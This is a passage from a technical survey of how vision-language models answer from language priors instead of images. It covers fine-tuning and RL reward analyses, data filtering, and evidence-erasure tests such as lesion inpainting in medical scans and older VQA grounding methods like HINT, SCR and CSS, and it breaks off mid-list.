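The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the model's learned expectation of which images $v$ go with the question $q$. If one kind of image dominates that expectation, the model answers roughly as it would if shown that image. On this account, a mirage is an answer about an imagined typical image. When the question is how many wheels a car has, the typical photograph shows a car with four, so the model answers "four". Images also tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is why, as Asadi and colleagues had observed, mirages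 about medical images lean towards alarming findings.

The averaging is an assumption that the proof doesn't establish, and it is hard to test from answers alone. If the model's expectation of images is accurate and it answers correctly for each one, the sum equals $p(a \mid q)$, the language prior. A model that averages over likely images of cars would then give the same answers as one that has only learned that "four" follows "how many wheels".

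Ordinary training does not constrain how a model responds to blank or wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with their correct images. When the image was blank or wrong, the model answered as if it supported the question 44.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 96.4% afterwards, including every time the image was blank. Its accuracy on correct images, the usual measure of success, rose from 49.0% to 56.2%.

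Some of that jump probably comes from the short reference answers, which are typically about three tokens long. A three-token reply has no room to mention that the picture is black. Simply instructing the original model to answer directly and without explanation raised its mirage rate to 89.9%. Whatever the cause, nothing in the fine-tuning data discouraged the change. TIDE, the paper's main method, adds blank and wrong images to the training data with instructions to decline.

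### Why optimisation may favour the text

Training can produce a model that counts or one that guesses, depending on the path it takes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this path favours text because the language model has already learned a great deal before it receives its first image. It therefore starts close to the best text-only answer, which leaves little error for the visual components to correct. They call this gradient starvation, a term from a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues that describes how a feature that explains the data early in training suppresses the learning of other features.

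The wheel-counting example shows how this could happen. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes up the score of the right answer with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. A model that starts at even odds between "three" and "four" gets a push of 0.5 from every car. One that starts with "four" at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 from each four-wheeled car and 0.95 from each three-wheeled one, which averages 0.095 if 95% of the cars have four wheels. The visual components therefore receive about a fifth as much correction. They still receive some because only the image separates the two kinds of car, so on this arithmetic the model could still learn to count, but slowly.

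Direct evidence that this happens in VLMs is thin. All ten of the original models that Ahmed and colleagues tested produced mirages. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, brings in the image through separate attention layers instead of placing visual tokens among the words, and it produced mirages for 70.6% of blank or wrong images. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one architecture, but mirage rates can't be used to tell which components learned slowly in training. A stronger language model doesn't always raise the mirage rate either. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion. But Zhang and colleagues found that the larger model was better at guessing answers to three video benchmarks without the video, with an average accuracy of 48.1% compared with 39.2% for the smaller one.

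Older work on contrastive training demonstrates, in a controlled setting, that a model can learn one feature at the expense of others. In contrastive training, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors and mismatched ones different vectors. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known result, and many VLMs take their vision encoder from a model of this type. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) begin with a picture that has two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and a car on a street". The encoder can match the picture with the first caption without any information about the street. They argue that contrastive training therefore keeps only what is sufficient for the match and suppresses the rest. Their theorem assumes that training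 discards everything it can, which the loss does not strictly require, so they also tested the idea.

The researchers gave each image and its captions a unique number, written in small digits across the image and added to the end of each caption. The numbers are unrelated to what the image shows, but they are enough to match every image with its captions. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched images and captions perfectly when the test set included the digits. The table shows how often the top-ranked caption was correct when the test set had no digits. The last two columns show results for training with digits plus one of two remedies. Latent target decoding makes the caption's vector retain enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning, and implicit feature modification disturbs whichever features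 the model currently relies on.

| Model and dataset | Trained without digits | Trained with digits | With target decoding | With feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ learned only the digits. CLIP, which could already match images and captions well, did worse after fine-tuning than before. When the researchers added the digits to only the images or only the captions, CLIP's performance held up and that of VSE++ slipped only slightly, so the digits were not simply obscuring the pictures. Both remedies helped CLIP, but neither restored its original accuracy.

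The result fits the accounting above. Once a model has the digits, the rest of the picture carries no further information about which caption matches, so ignoring it adds 0 bits to the loss. The experiment goes further than the loss-equivalence proof by showing that training actually leads models to ignore the rest of the picture, and even erases abilities that a model already had. But the digits are an extreme case because they are right every time, whereas "cars have four wheels" fails for one car in twenty in the example. Contrastive matching is also a different task from answering questions.

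### Rewards based on the answer alone

Reinforcement learning replaces the reference answer's probability with a reward, and a similar gap opens. *Evidence-RL* uses the term "evidence-closed" for training whose reward depends only on text. Let $S$ be the reward, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, and $G$ a hidden variable that is 1 if the answer came from the visual evidence and 0 if it came from a shortcut. If the trainer computes $S$ from the question and the answer alone, then

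$$I(S; G \mid \hat{Y}, Q) = 0$$

For a given question and answer, the reward is the same however the model arrived at the answer, so it carries no information about $G$. A more capable judge doesn't help, because its input doesn't contain that information. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because although a judge could mark down a model that openly argues from what sedans usually have, a model can also write "I can see four wheels" without having checked the image.

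A reward for correctness depends more on the image, since the reference answer comes from it. Over the whole dataset, a model that counts the wheels gets the reward for every car, while one that always guesses "four" gets it for 95% of them. But GRPO compares answers to the same question about the same image. Suppose a model answers "three" 5% of the time and "four" otherwise, whatever the image shows, and the trainer samples eight answers per image. In 66% of groups, all eight answers are "four", so their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. The other 34% contain at least one "three". Since 95% of the cars have four wheels, the groups that reinforce "four" outnumber those that reinforce "three" by nineteen to one.

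*Evidence-RL* reports that when only correctness was rewarded, about 95% of groups on counting and similar tasks had no variation in reward. That figure may depend on the task and on how finely the reward grades an answer, since rewards varied in every group in another of the paper's diagnostics. Even when rewards vary, a correct guess receives the same reward as a correct count.

The paper's formal version covers a broader case. If two models give the same answers and earn the same rewards for the same images, no training objective built from those quantities can distinguish them, even if only one model uses the evidence. This is true almost by definition, but it means that a trainer who wants to tell the models apart needs counterfactual inputs. *Evidence-RL* creates these by removing the evidence region from the image, and bases its reward on them.

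### Removing questions that need no image

A simpler response is to change the questions and leave the loss and the reward alone. If a question's wording gives away the answer, $I(A; V \mid Q)$ is close to zero and training on it does not encourage the model to use the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed such questions from Video-R1-260K, a training set of 116,248 questions about videos and 146,823 about images.

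They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the text of each question and any answer options, without the video or image, and kept only the questions it got wrong. That left 181,710 of the 263,071 questions, or 69.1%. The text of the discarded questions hinted at the answer in several ways. A question about how a cookie changes after someone decorates it had the option "It becomes more colorful". Another asked where a person was pouring cooking oil, and the wok was the only sensible choice among options that included the sink and the floor. GPT-5-mini also correctly guessed that a cat was grooming itself.

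The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions with GRPO and tested it on three video benchmarks. They compared it with the original model and with Video-R1, an earlier model that other researchers had trained on the full set. The table gives average accuracy, depending on how many frames of each video the models received:

| Frames | Original model | All questions (Video-R1) | Filtered questions |
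|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The filtered model beat Video-R1 by 4.6 to 6.2 points with less data. On the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from text alone, it led by 3.5 to 5.0 points. Training on video questions did not harm its performance on images, and its MMMU score rose from 56.7% to 58.7%.

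The filtered model leads Video-R1 by 6.2 points at 64 frames, but more than half of that lead exists because Video-R1 did worse than the model it started from. The text-answerable questions may not have caused that decline. Two-thirds of the lead comes from one benchmark, MMVU, where Video-R1 scored 53.2% and the filtered model 65.6%. Video-R1's developers had also prepared 165,000 worked examples for supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. A supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.4% on MMVU, compared with 62.6% for the original, so the decline could have happened at that stage. Isolating the filter's effect would require training both models with the same recipe and the same number of questions.

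The gain over the original model, 2.2 to 2.4 points, is a safer estimate of what the whole procedure achieved. Going from 16 to 64 frames improves the filtered model by 2.7 points and the original by 2.6, so the training seems to have preserved the model's ability to use extra frames without adding to it. Zhang and colleagues instead take the filtered model's steady improvement with more frames as a sign that it uses the video better.

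Stricter filtering did not clearly help. Zhang and colleagues built two smaller sets by combining results from GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Average accuracy at 32 frames rose from 58.5% to 58.9% with the set of 160,837 questions, but fell to 58.2% with the set of 147,850. They suggest that the smallest set had lost too much variety, though differences this small may be noise.

Filtering one example at a time can also reverse the prior. In the wheel example, a text-only model that always answers "four" gets 95% of the cars right, so the filter discards those cars and keeps only the three-wheeled ones. "Three" is then always correct, and $I(A; V \mid Q)$ for wheel questions is zero again. Video-R1-260K is much more varied, so the effect there may be slight. The paired images in VQA v2 avoid this problem because each pair keeps the usual answer alongside an exception.

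Nor does a text-only filter catch cues within the image, since a question can defeat GPT-5-mini and still be answerable from the background.

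## Removing evidence to test what an answer depends on

To find out whether an answer depends on the car's wheels, a researcher has to change the picture and ask the question again. The possible changes run from coarse to fine:

| Change | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Whether the text is enough to answer | Whether the model uses an image when it has one |
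| Supply a blank image | How the model answers when the picture is empty | Whether it reacts to the missing content or to the odd input |
| Supply the wrong image | Whether the answer depends on the picture at all | Which part of the picture matters |
| Remove the wheels | Whether the answer changes when the evidence goes | Whether the model reacts to the missing wheels or to traces of the edit |
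| Make the same edit elsewhere (control edit) | How much the edit itself disturbs the answer | Whether the first edit removed all the evidence |

### Missing, blank and wrong images

Supplying a blank image looks like the same test as withholding the image, but it can give a different result. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, put the same 400 medical questions to several models under different conditions. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for two versions with further reinforcement learning:

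| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled patches | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained further on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained further on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

The first and third models appear to depend on the picture about equally in the grey-image test, where they lose 13.0 and 12.5 points, but they lose 22.0 and 4.0 points when the image is missing. The original model may have lost more without an image because it more often declined to answer or answered in an unusable form, which would count as an error.

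Whether a model abstains also depends on how the visual evidence is removed. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, gave seven open models the option of answering "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images obscured by random noise, for 5% of images with three-quarters of the area blacked out, and never when the image was missing. Testing only with noise would make this model look good at abstaining.

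For the wrong-image test, Zafar and colleagues replaced each picture with a very similar one that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the benchmarks. The models were already much less accurate on the medical questions, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The recorded answer for the replacement picture also seems to belong to that picture's own question. If so, the swap does not guarantee that the right answer to the original question has changed.

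Replacing an image with another, even a perfectly chosen one, changes everything in the picture at once, so a model that answers differently may be reacting to the lighting or the camera angle. *Evidence-RL* raises this objection to all whole-image tests, arguing that they can show that a model is sensitive to the image, but not that its answer depends on the part that determines the correct answer.

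### Removing the evidence region

Lan and colleagues made their edits more local. They took questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph, and kept those for which the right answer was "yes". They then blacked out the object's exact outline, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Google's Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often six of the models still answered "yes":

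| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The two columns for blacked-out objects overstate how badly the models did. A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is good evidence of a glove. A black rectangle hides the glove but doesn't remove it from the scene, so "yes" is still a sensible guess if the picture shows a baseball player with one arm outstretched. Only the replacement makes "yes" wrong, provided the photograph has no second glove. The models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time after the replacement.

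Most researchers now remove an object by inpainting, in which an image model fills the hole with plausible surroundings. This makes the object absent rather than hidden, but the inpainting model's own priors can affect what it adds. A model trained on ordinary photographs might fill the gap under a car with a new wheel. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) therefore treats the inpainting tool as a possible confound. Its main findings held when all the images were regenerated with a second tool of a different type.

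In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove an expected part from each of 118 photographs, such as the engines from an aeroplane, and discarded failed edits by hand. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, the models answered that the part was visible 93% to 98% of the time. On the edited ones, they correctly chose "not visible" from 44.1% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

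Sonnet scored low partly because it hedged, choosing "clearly visible" for only 16.1% of the edited photographs and "hard to see" for 39.8%. Even when Guo and colleagues told the models beforehand that an object detector had failed to find the part, no model chose "not visible" more than 73% of the time. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that models often follow their priors on edited pictures, though its prompts deliberately cued the usual answer.

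These experiments have no control edits, so the models' correct answers are hard to interpret. A model's answer that an aeroplane has no engines may be based on the bare wing or on a smudge left by the edit where the question led it to expect an engine.

### Measuring how far support falls

An answer can stay the same while the model's support for it weakens. Lan and colleagues measured the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and found that blacking out the object lowered it even when the answer remained "yes". *Evidence-RL* applies the same idea to any answer. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the score for a region $\Omega$ is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the region is removed:

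$$s(\Omega) = \log \frac{P(y \mid q, I)}{P(y \mid q, I_{-\Omega})}$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for the answer, and $I_{-\Omega}$ is the image without the region. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 0.90 for the original photograph and 0.60 after the wheels are removed. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.90 / 0.60), or 0.41. The model would answer "four" both times, so a test that recorded only answers would find no effect. If the probability had stayed at 0.90, the score would be zero, and the model apparently would not need the wheels to answer "four".

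The score depends on how the region is removed. *Evidence-RL* leaves the pixels unchanged and replaces the region's visual tokens with the average of neighbouring ones, which avoids an obvious black patch. But by that stage, the token for the bonnet may already contain information about the wheels. Lan and colleagues mention this problem when discussing a similar experiment, in which randomly deleting three-quarters of the visual tokens lowered two models' accuracy on POPE by only about 3 points. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignores the wheels or that the edit didn't remove all the information about them.

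A high score is also ambiguous, because any edit to the image may change a model's output. *Evidence-RL* therefore repeats the removal on other regions of equal size and uses the results as a baseline. If removing a patch of tarmac lowers the probability of "four" from 0.90 to 0.85, the tarmac's score is 0.06, and about 0.35 of the original 0.41 is attributable to the wheels. If the tarmac also scores 0.41, the answer depends no more on the wheels than on the tarmac.

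### Early paired edits on photographs

Comparing relevant with irrelevant removals is an older idea than current VLMs. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) edited photographs from VQA v2 in two ways. In one set, they removed an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other, they removed one of the objects the question asked the model to count, so the answer should have dropped by one. They removed only objects that covered less than a tenth of the picture, because their inpainting network produced bad distortions when it filled larger holes.

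Agarwal and colleagues tested three models of the time, none of which contained a large language model. Removing an irrelevant object changed 17.9% of the simplest model's answers, and 7.9% and 6.5% of the other two models' answers. Some changes were improvements, as when the models named a balloon's colour correctly after a pink umbrella was removed. In the simplest model, changes from wrong to right (6.9% of cases) were nearly as common as changes from right to wrong (7.4%). Agarwal and colleagues argue that the models must have been using the removed object, because a random disturbance would almost never produce the right answer from 3,000 candidates. This doesn't follow, because a small disturbance can flip the answer when a model scores "yes" and "no" almost equally.

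Edits that made the original answer wrong explain few of the changes in the models' answers. Three people checked 4,960 edited examples, drawn from those where at least one model had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 91% of cases, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct.

On the counting questions, 78% to 81% of answers did not drop by one after the edit. The models were only 39% to 50% accurate before the edit, so much of this is ordinary miscounting. Correct counts that became wrong made up 29% to 32% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues used both edits that should change an answer and edits that should not, but they applied them to different questions and reported the results separately. Subtracting one result from the other requires both kinds of edit on the same image, with the same question.

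### Erasing lesions from medical images

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, does this with medical scans. The images come from public datasets in which experts have outlined each lesion, meaning an abnormality such as a polyp or a tumour. They cover colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans called SLAKE. The procedure for one image of a polyp is as follows:

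1. Widen the expert's outline by five pixels and fill it with LaMa, an inpainting network, so that the polyp disappears.
2. Take the same widened outline, move it to a random patch of tissue that doesn't touch the polyp, and fill it with the same tool. This is the control edit, and it leaves every pixel of the polyp unchanged.
3. Ask "Is there a polyp?" about the original, the erased version and the control version.

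Automatic checks reject an erasure if the filled region still stands out from its surroundings or if a trained detector can spot the edit. The test also includes unedited images without a lesion, and images too degraded to use. Each model can zoom in or adjust the contrast before it responds. It can then assert the finding, deny it, refer the case to a doctor or ask for a better image.

The main measure is the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG), which compares how often a model denies the finding or refers the case after each edit:

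$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{deny or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{deny or refer} \mid \text{control edit})$$

Suppose that four invented models each receive 100 erased images and the 100 matching controls, and that they never ask for a better image:

| Invented model | Denies or refers, erased | Denies or refers, control | ESG | Erased lesions asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the evidence | 80 | 10 | 0.70 | 20% |
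| Leans towards "present" | 40 | 10 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Leans towards "absent" | 95 | 85 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Always says "absent" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The last model never reports a lesion that has been erased, but it has learned nothing from the images, and its ESG is zero. A model that always outputs "present" also scores zero, and a model that reacts the same way to an edit anywhere in the image scores zero on average. A perfect model would score 1.

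ESG also falls when a model misses a lesion, because it then denies the finding in both versions. A low ESG can therefore come from poor detection as well as from reliance on the prior. Gurram reports accuracy on the intact lesions separately, which helps distinguish the two causes.

Changes in log-probability show effects that an ESG based on answers would miss. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, Gurram measured the log-odds of a "present" reply over an "absent" one. Erasing the whole lesion lowered them by 3.58 on average, which divides the odds by about 36. Erasing half of it lowered them by only 0.41, and the control edit by 0.07. These changes are meaningful only within a case, because the "present" reply includes the coordinates of a box around the lesion, which makes it longer and therefore less probable on every image. As a result, the sign of the raw log-odds matched the model's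 answer only 63% of the time.

### Frontier models and erased lesions

The main test has 507 cases. Of these, 219 contain a lesion and appear in three versions (original, erased and control), and 288 are lesion-free images. With 170 degraded images, that makes 1,115 views. Gurram ran nine frontier models on them at the end of October 2026. In the table, "intact lesions" are the originals and controls together, 438 views in all:

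| Model | Intact lesions answered correctly | Erased lesions asserted | Findings asserted on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
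| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

The frontier models found intact lesions about equally well, but they reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions as present. Changing the prompt or settings had only a moderate effect. On a subset of 150 cases, Gurram tested three of the models with a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning, higher image resolution and a plain prompt without tools. They still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions as present. The cautious prompt lowered the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 54.4% to 44.1% but barely changed it for Gemini 4 Argon.

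The last row shows why the rate of asserted erased lesions isn't enough to judge a model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, asserted only 12 of the 219, fewer than any frontier model and fewer than the small model that Gurram trained for this task, which asserted 9.6%. But it gave the right answer for only 63 of the 438 views with the lesion intact, and its ESG is lower than every frontier model's. Gurram says that it answers "absent" to nearly everything. That can't fully explain its results, because it asserted a finding on a quarter of the lesion-free images, though these include a much larger share of SLAKE scans than the lesion images do.

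Gurram attributes the frontier models' results to their often answering from the question and neglecting the image. Results on the lesion-free images are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. A model that relied only on the wording "Is there a polyp?" would assert a polyp as often in a healthy colon as in one with the polyp erased, but each frontier model asserted findings 25 to 34 points more often on the erased images. The different mix of scans may account for some of that gap. Any remaining gap must come from the models responding to something in the erased images, possibly the surroundings or a part of the disease that the edit left behind.

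### What physicians found in the erased images

Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each with a year's training, read 128 of the test images in random order without knowing which were edited: 32 originals, 32 erased images, 32 controls and 32 lesion-free images. They judged whether each image was edited and whether the finding was present.

The physicians were barely better than chance at spotting the edits, so the inpainting looked natural. They called the finding present in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%), compared with 58 of 64 (91%) for the controls, where the lesion was untouched. Erasure therefore removed much, but not all, of what they were responding to. Before the study, Gurram had set 10% as the highest rate that would count as a successful erasure. That target was probably unrealistic for these readers, who called a finding present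 in 23 of 64 readings (36%) of lesion-free images.

If "cannot tell" counts as a referral, the physicians denied or referred 29 of 64 erased readings and 6 of 64 control readings, for an ESG of 0.36. Both that figure and their 54.7% fall within the range of the frontier models. This rough comparison covers only 32 of the 219 lesions, and specialists might do better. Still, it means the headline figure of 41% to 62% can't be read as the rate at which models report findings without any visible basis.

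The models' answers also tended to match the physicians' judgements about which images still showed something. The readers' majority verdict was that 13 erased images still had a finding, and the nine frontier models together reported one in 82% of their answers about these. The rate was 36% on the other 19 images and 26% on the ten that both physicians considered clear, though the last figure has a 95% interval of 10% to 42% because there were so few images. Four of the 13 images came with the question "Is there an abnormality?", so a second abnormality elsewhere in the scan would make "yes" correct. The physicians gave no reasons for their judgements, so it isn't known what they noticed in the other nine. They may have seen indirect signs, such as tissue pushed out of place by a tumour, which would remain after the tumour was erased.

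Incomplete erasure lowers the ESG that even a perfect reader of images could reach. It matters less for comparing models on the same images, since all of them face the same leftovers. How much it matters depends on the type of scan:

| Type of scan | Physicians: finding present, erased | Physicians: finding present, lesion-free | Frontier models: erased lesions asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 45% |
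| Brain MRI | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 46% |
| SLAKE (CT and MRI) | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 49% |
| Chest X-ray | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 60% |
| Breast ultrasound | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 71% |

The evidence that erasure worked is strongest for colonoscopy. Polyps are distinct growths with clear edges, and after they were erased, physicians reported polyps about as rarely as they did in healthy colons. In SLAKE, physicians also reported findings at similar rates in erased and healthy scans, but they did so in half of the healthy scans, so the match is weak evidence. In brain MRI, they reported findings in most of the erased images but few of the healthy ones.

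On all 83 colonoscopy cases, the frontier models found 96% of the polyps in the unedited images and still reported 45% of them after Gurram had erased them. The rate for erased polyps ranged from 31% for Gemini 4 Argon to 58% for GPT-6 Astra. Leftover traces of the polyps are unlikely to explain most of these false reports, but the physicians read only six of the erased colonoscopy images. A larger reading by board-certified specialists, covering 212 images of all types, is still in progress.

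## Early methods for visual question answering and what their gains measured

Researchers can also use evidence masking to train a model. For example, a model asked the color of a man's tie may still answer "green" after the tie has been removed from the photograph. A trainer can then add the altered picture to the training data and mark "green" as wrong. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried this and several related methods, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers in training are rare in the test, rose from about 40% to more than 60%. Many of them took the rise as evidence that their models had begun to use the images. Control experiments then showed that models could make similar gains without learning which part of an image mattered.

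Most of this work started from UpDn, which scores a fixed list of answers and usually receives a photograph as 36 regions.

### Training models to use the regions that people use

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents HINT, a method that trains a model to depend most on the parts of an image that people need to answer a question. Records of these parts came from an earlier project, in which people sharpened regions of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. The records covered about 6% of the dataset.

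It measures dependence with a gradient. Write $v_i$ for the numbers that describe region $i$, and $P(a)$ for the model's score for answer $a$. The sensitivity of the answer to the region is

$$S(a, v_i) = \bigl(\nabla_{v_i} P(a)\bigr)^T \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In words, it is how fast the score changes when all the numbers in $v_i$ rise together. Whenever the model and the human records rank two regions in opposite orders, HINT adds the difference between the model's two sensitivities to the loss. Training reduces these differences along with the ordinary loss for wrong answers.

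A gradient only estimates how the score would change if a region were removed. When Selvaraju and colleagues masked regions and measured the actual change, it had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the model's attention weights. That may be why training the attention weights to match the human records did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (39.4%, against 39.5% for plain UpDn), while HINT raised it to 46.7%.

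A model can also depend on the right region and still give the wrong answer, as Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, pointed out. Asked what a man was eating, UpDn relied on the banana in the picture but answered "hot dog", which was much more common in training. Their method, SCR, first finds the important region $v^*$ that most affects the correct answer, and strengthens its effect. It then takes up to five wrong answers that outrank the correct one and reduces

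$$\mathcal{L}_{crit} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{B}} w(a)\,\bigl(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{gt}, v^*)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of these wrong answers, $a_{gt}$ is the correct answer, and $w(a)$ is a weight that is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". In the example, the banana comes to count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana".

SCR reached 49.5% when the important regions came from people's written explanations of their answers, and 48.5% with no human guidance, using regions whose labels resembled the nouns in the question and answer. On average, the regions chosen without human guidance included only 57% of the objects picked out by the explanations, so SCR scored only one point lower with a much rougher guide to the evidence.

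### Random regions give the same gains

Shrestha and colleagues repeated both methods with deliberately bad guidance. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that training favoured the regions people had ignored. In another they gave every region a random score. They also devised a penalty that involves no regions at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A_{gt}) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

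BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's scores $P$ for all the listed answers are from a target. In the first term the target is the correct answer. In the second it is zero for every answer, so the model pays for any confident answer, right or wrong. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs for each method:

| Method and guidance | Training questions | Test questions | Yes/no (test) | Number (test) | Other (test) |
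|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UpDn | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
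| Penalty, no regions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

The type of guidance made no statistically significant difference. Any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the questions. Accuracy held up even when the random scores changed on every pass through the data, which left the model no consistent region to learn.

The penalty reached 48.9% without using regions, and Shrestha and colleagues needed to apply it to only 1% of the training data. The gains can therefore be explained without assuming that making a model more sensitive to any part of the image weakens its language prior.

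They conclude that all these methods work by making the model forget what it learned about common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 to 14 points, and nearly all of the gain on the test came from yes/no questions. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set, so anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" raises the score. Number questions, which depend heavily on locating objects, barely improved. On VQA v2, where that tendency is useful, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement there, but they had fine-tuned on the whole training set, including the questions without human records.

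Forgetting may not fully explain these results. A model that had only lost its bias toward "no" would get about half the yes/no questions right, but these models got 65% to 75%. They must also have used some information from the images or acquired a bias toward "yes".

To check whether the guidance had changed what the models depended on, Shrestha and colleagues introduced a measure called CPIG, for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded":

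$$\%\text{CPIG} = \frac{N_{\text{correct answer, improper grounding}}}{N_{\text{correct answer}}} \times 100\%$$

Grounding is improper if the region with the highest sensitivity is not among the three most relevant regions in the human guidance. With human guidance, CPIG was 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR. Both figures were lower than with inverted or random guidance, so human guidance improved grounding somewhat, but this did not make the models more accurate.

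CPIG is a strict measure because detected regions overlap, and a box around a man's chest may show his tie just as well as a box around the tie itself. HINT's grounding was also better than chance: its most influential region was in the top three for 30% of its correct answers, compared with about 8% for a region chosen at random from the 36.

The experiments refute the claim that HINT and SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by training models to use the relevant image regions. They do not show that good grounding is useless, and they did not test methods that mask the evidence.

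### Masking the evidence and changing the answer

The best-known of those methods is CSS, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*. For the question "What color is the man's tie?" and the answer "green", it works as follows:

1. Extract the nouns from the question and answer, and select the regions whose detected labels are closest to them in meaning. These candidates form the set $\mathcal{I}$.
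2. Score each candidate by its sensitivity $S(a, v_i)$ for the answer "green", using the same formula as SCR.
3. Starting from the highest score, add regions to the critical set $I^+$ until

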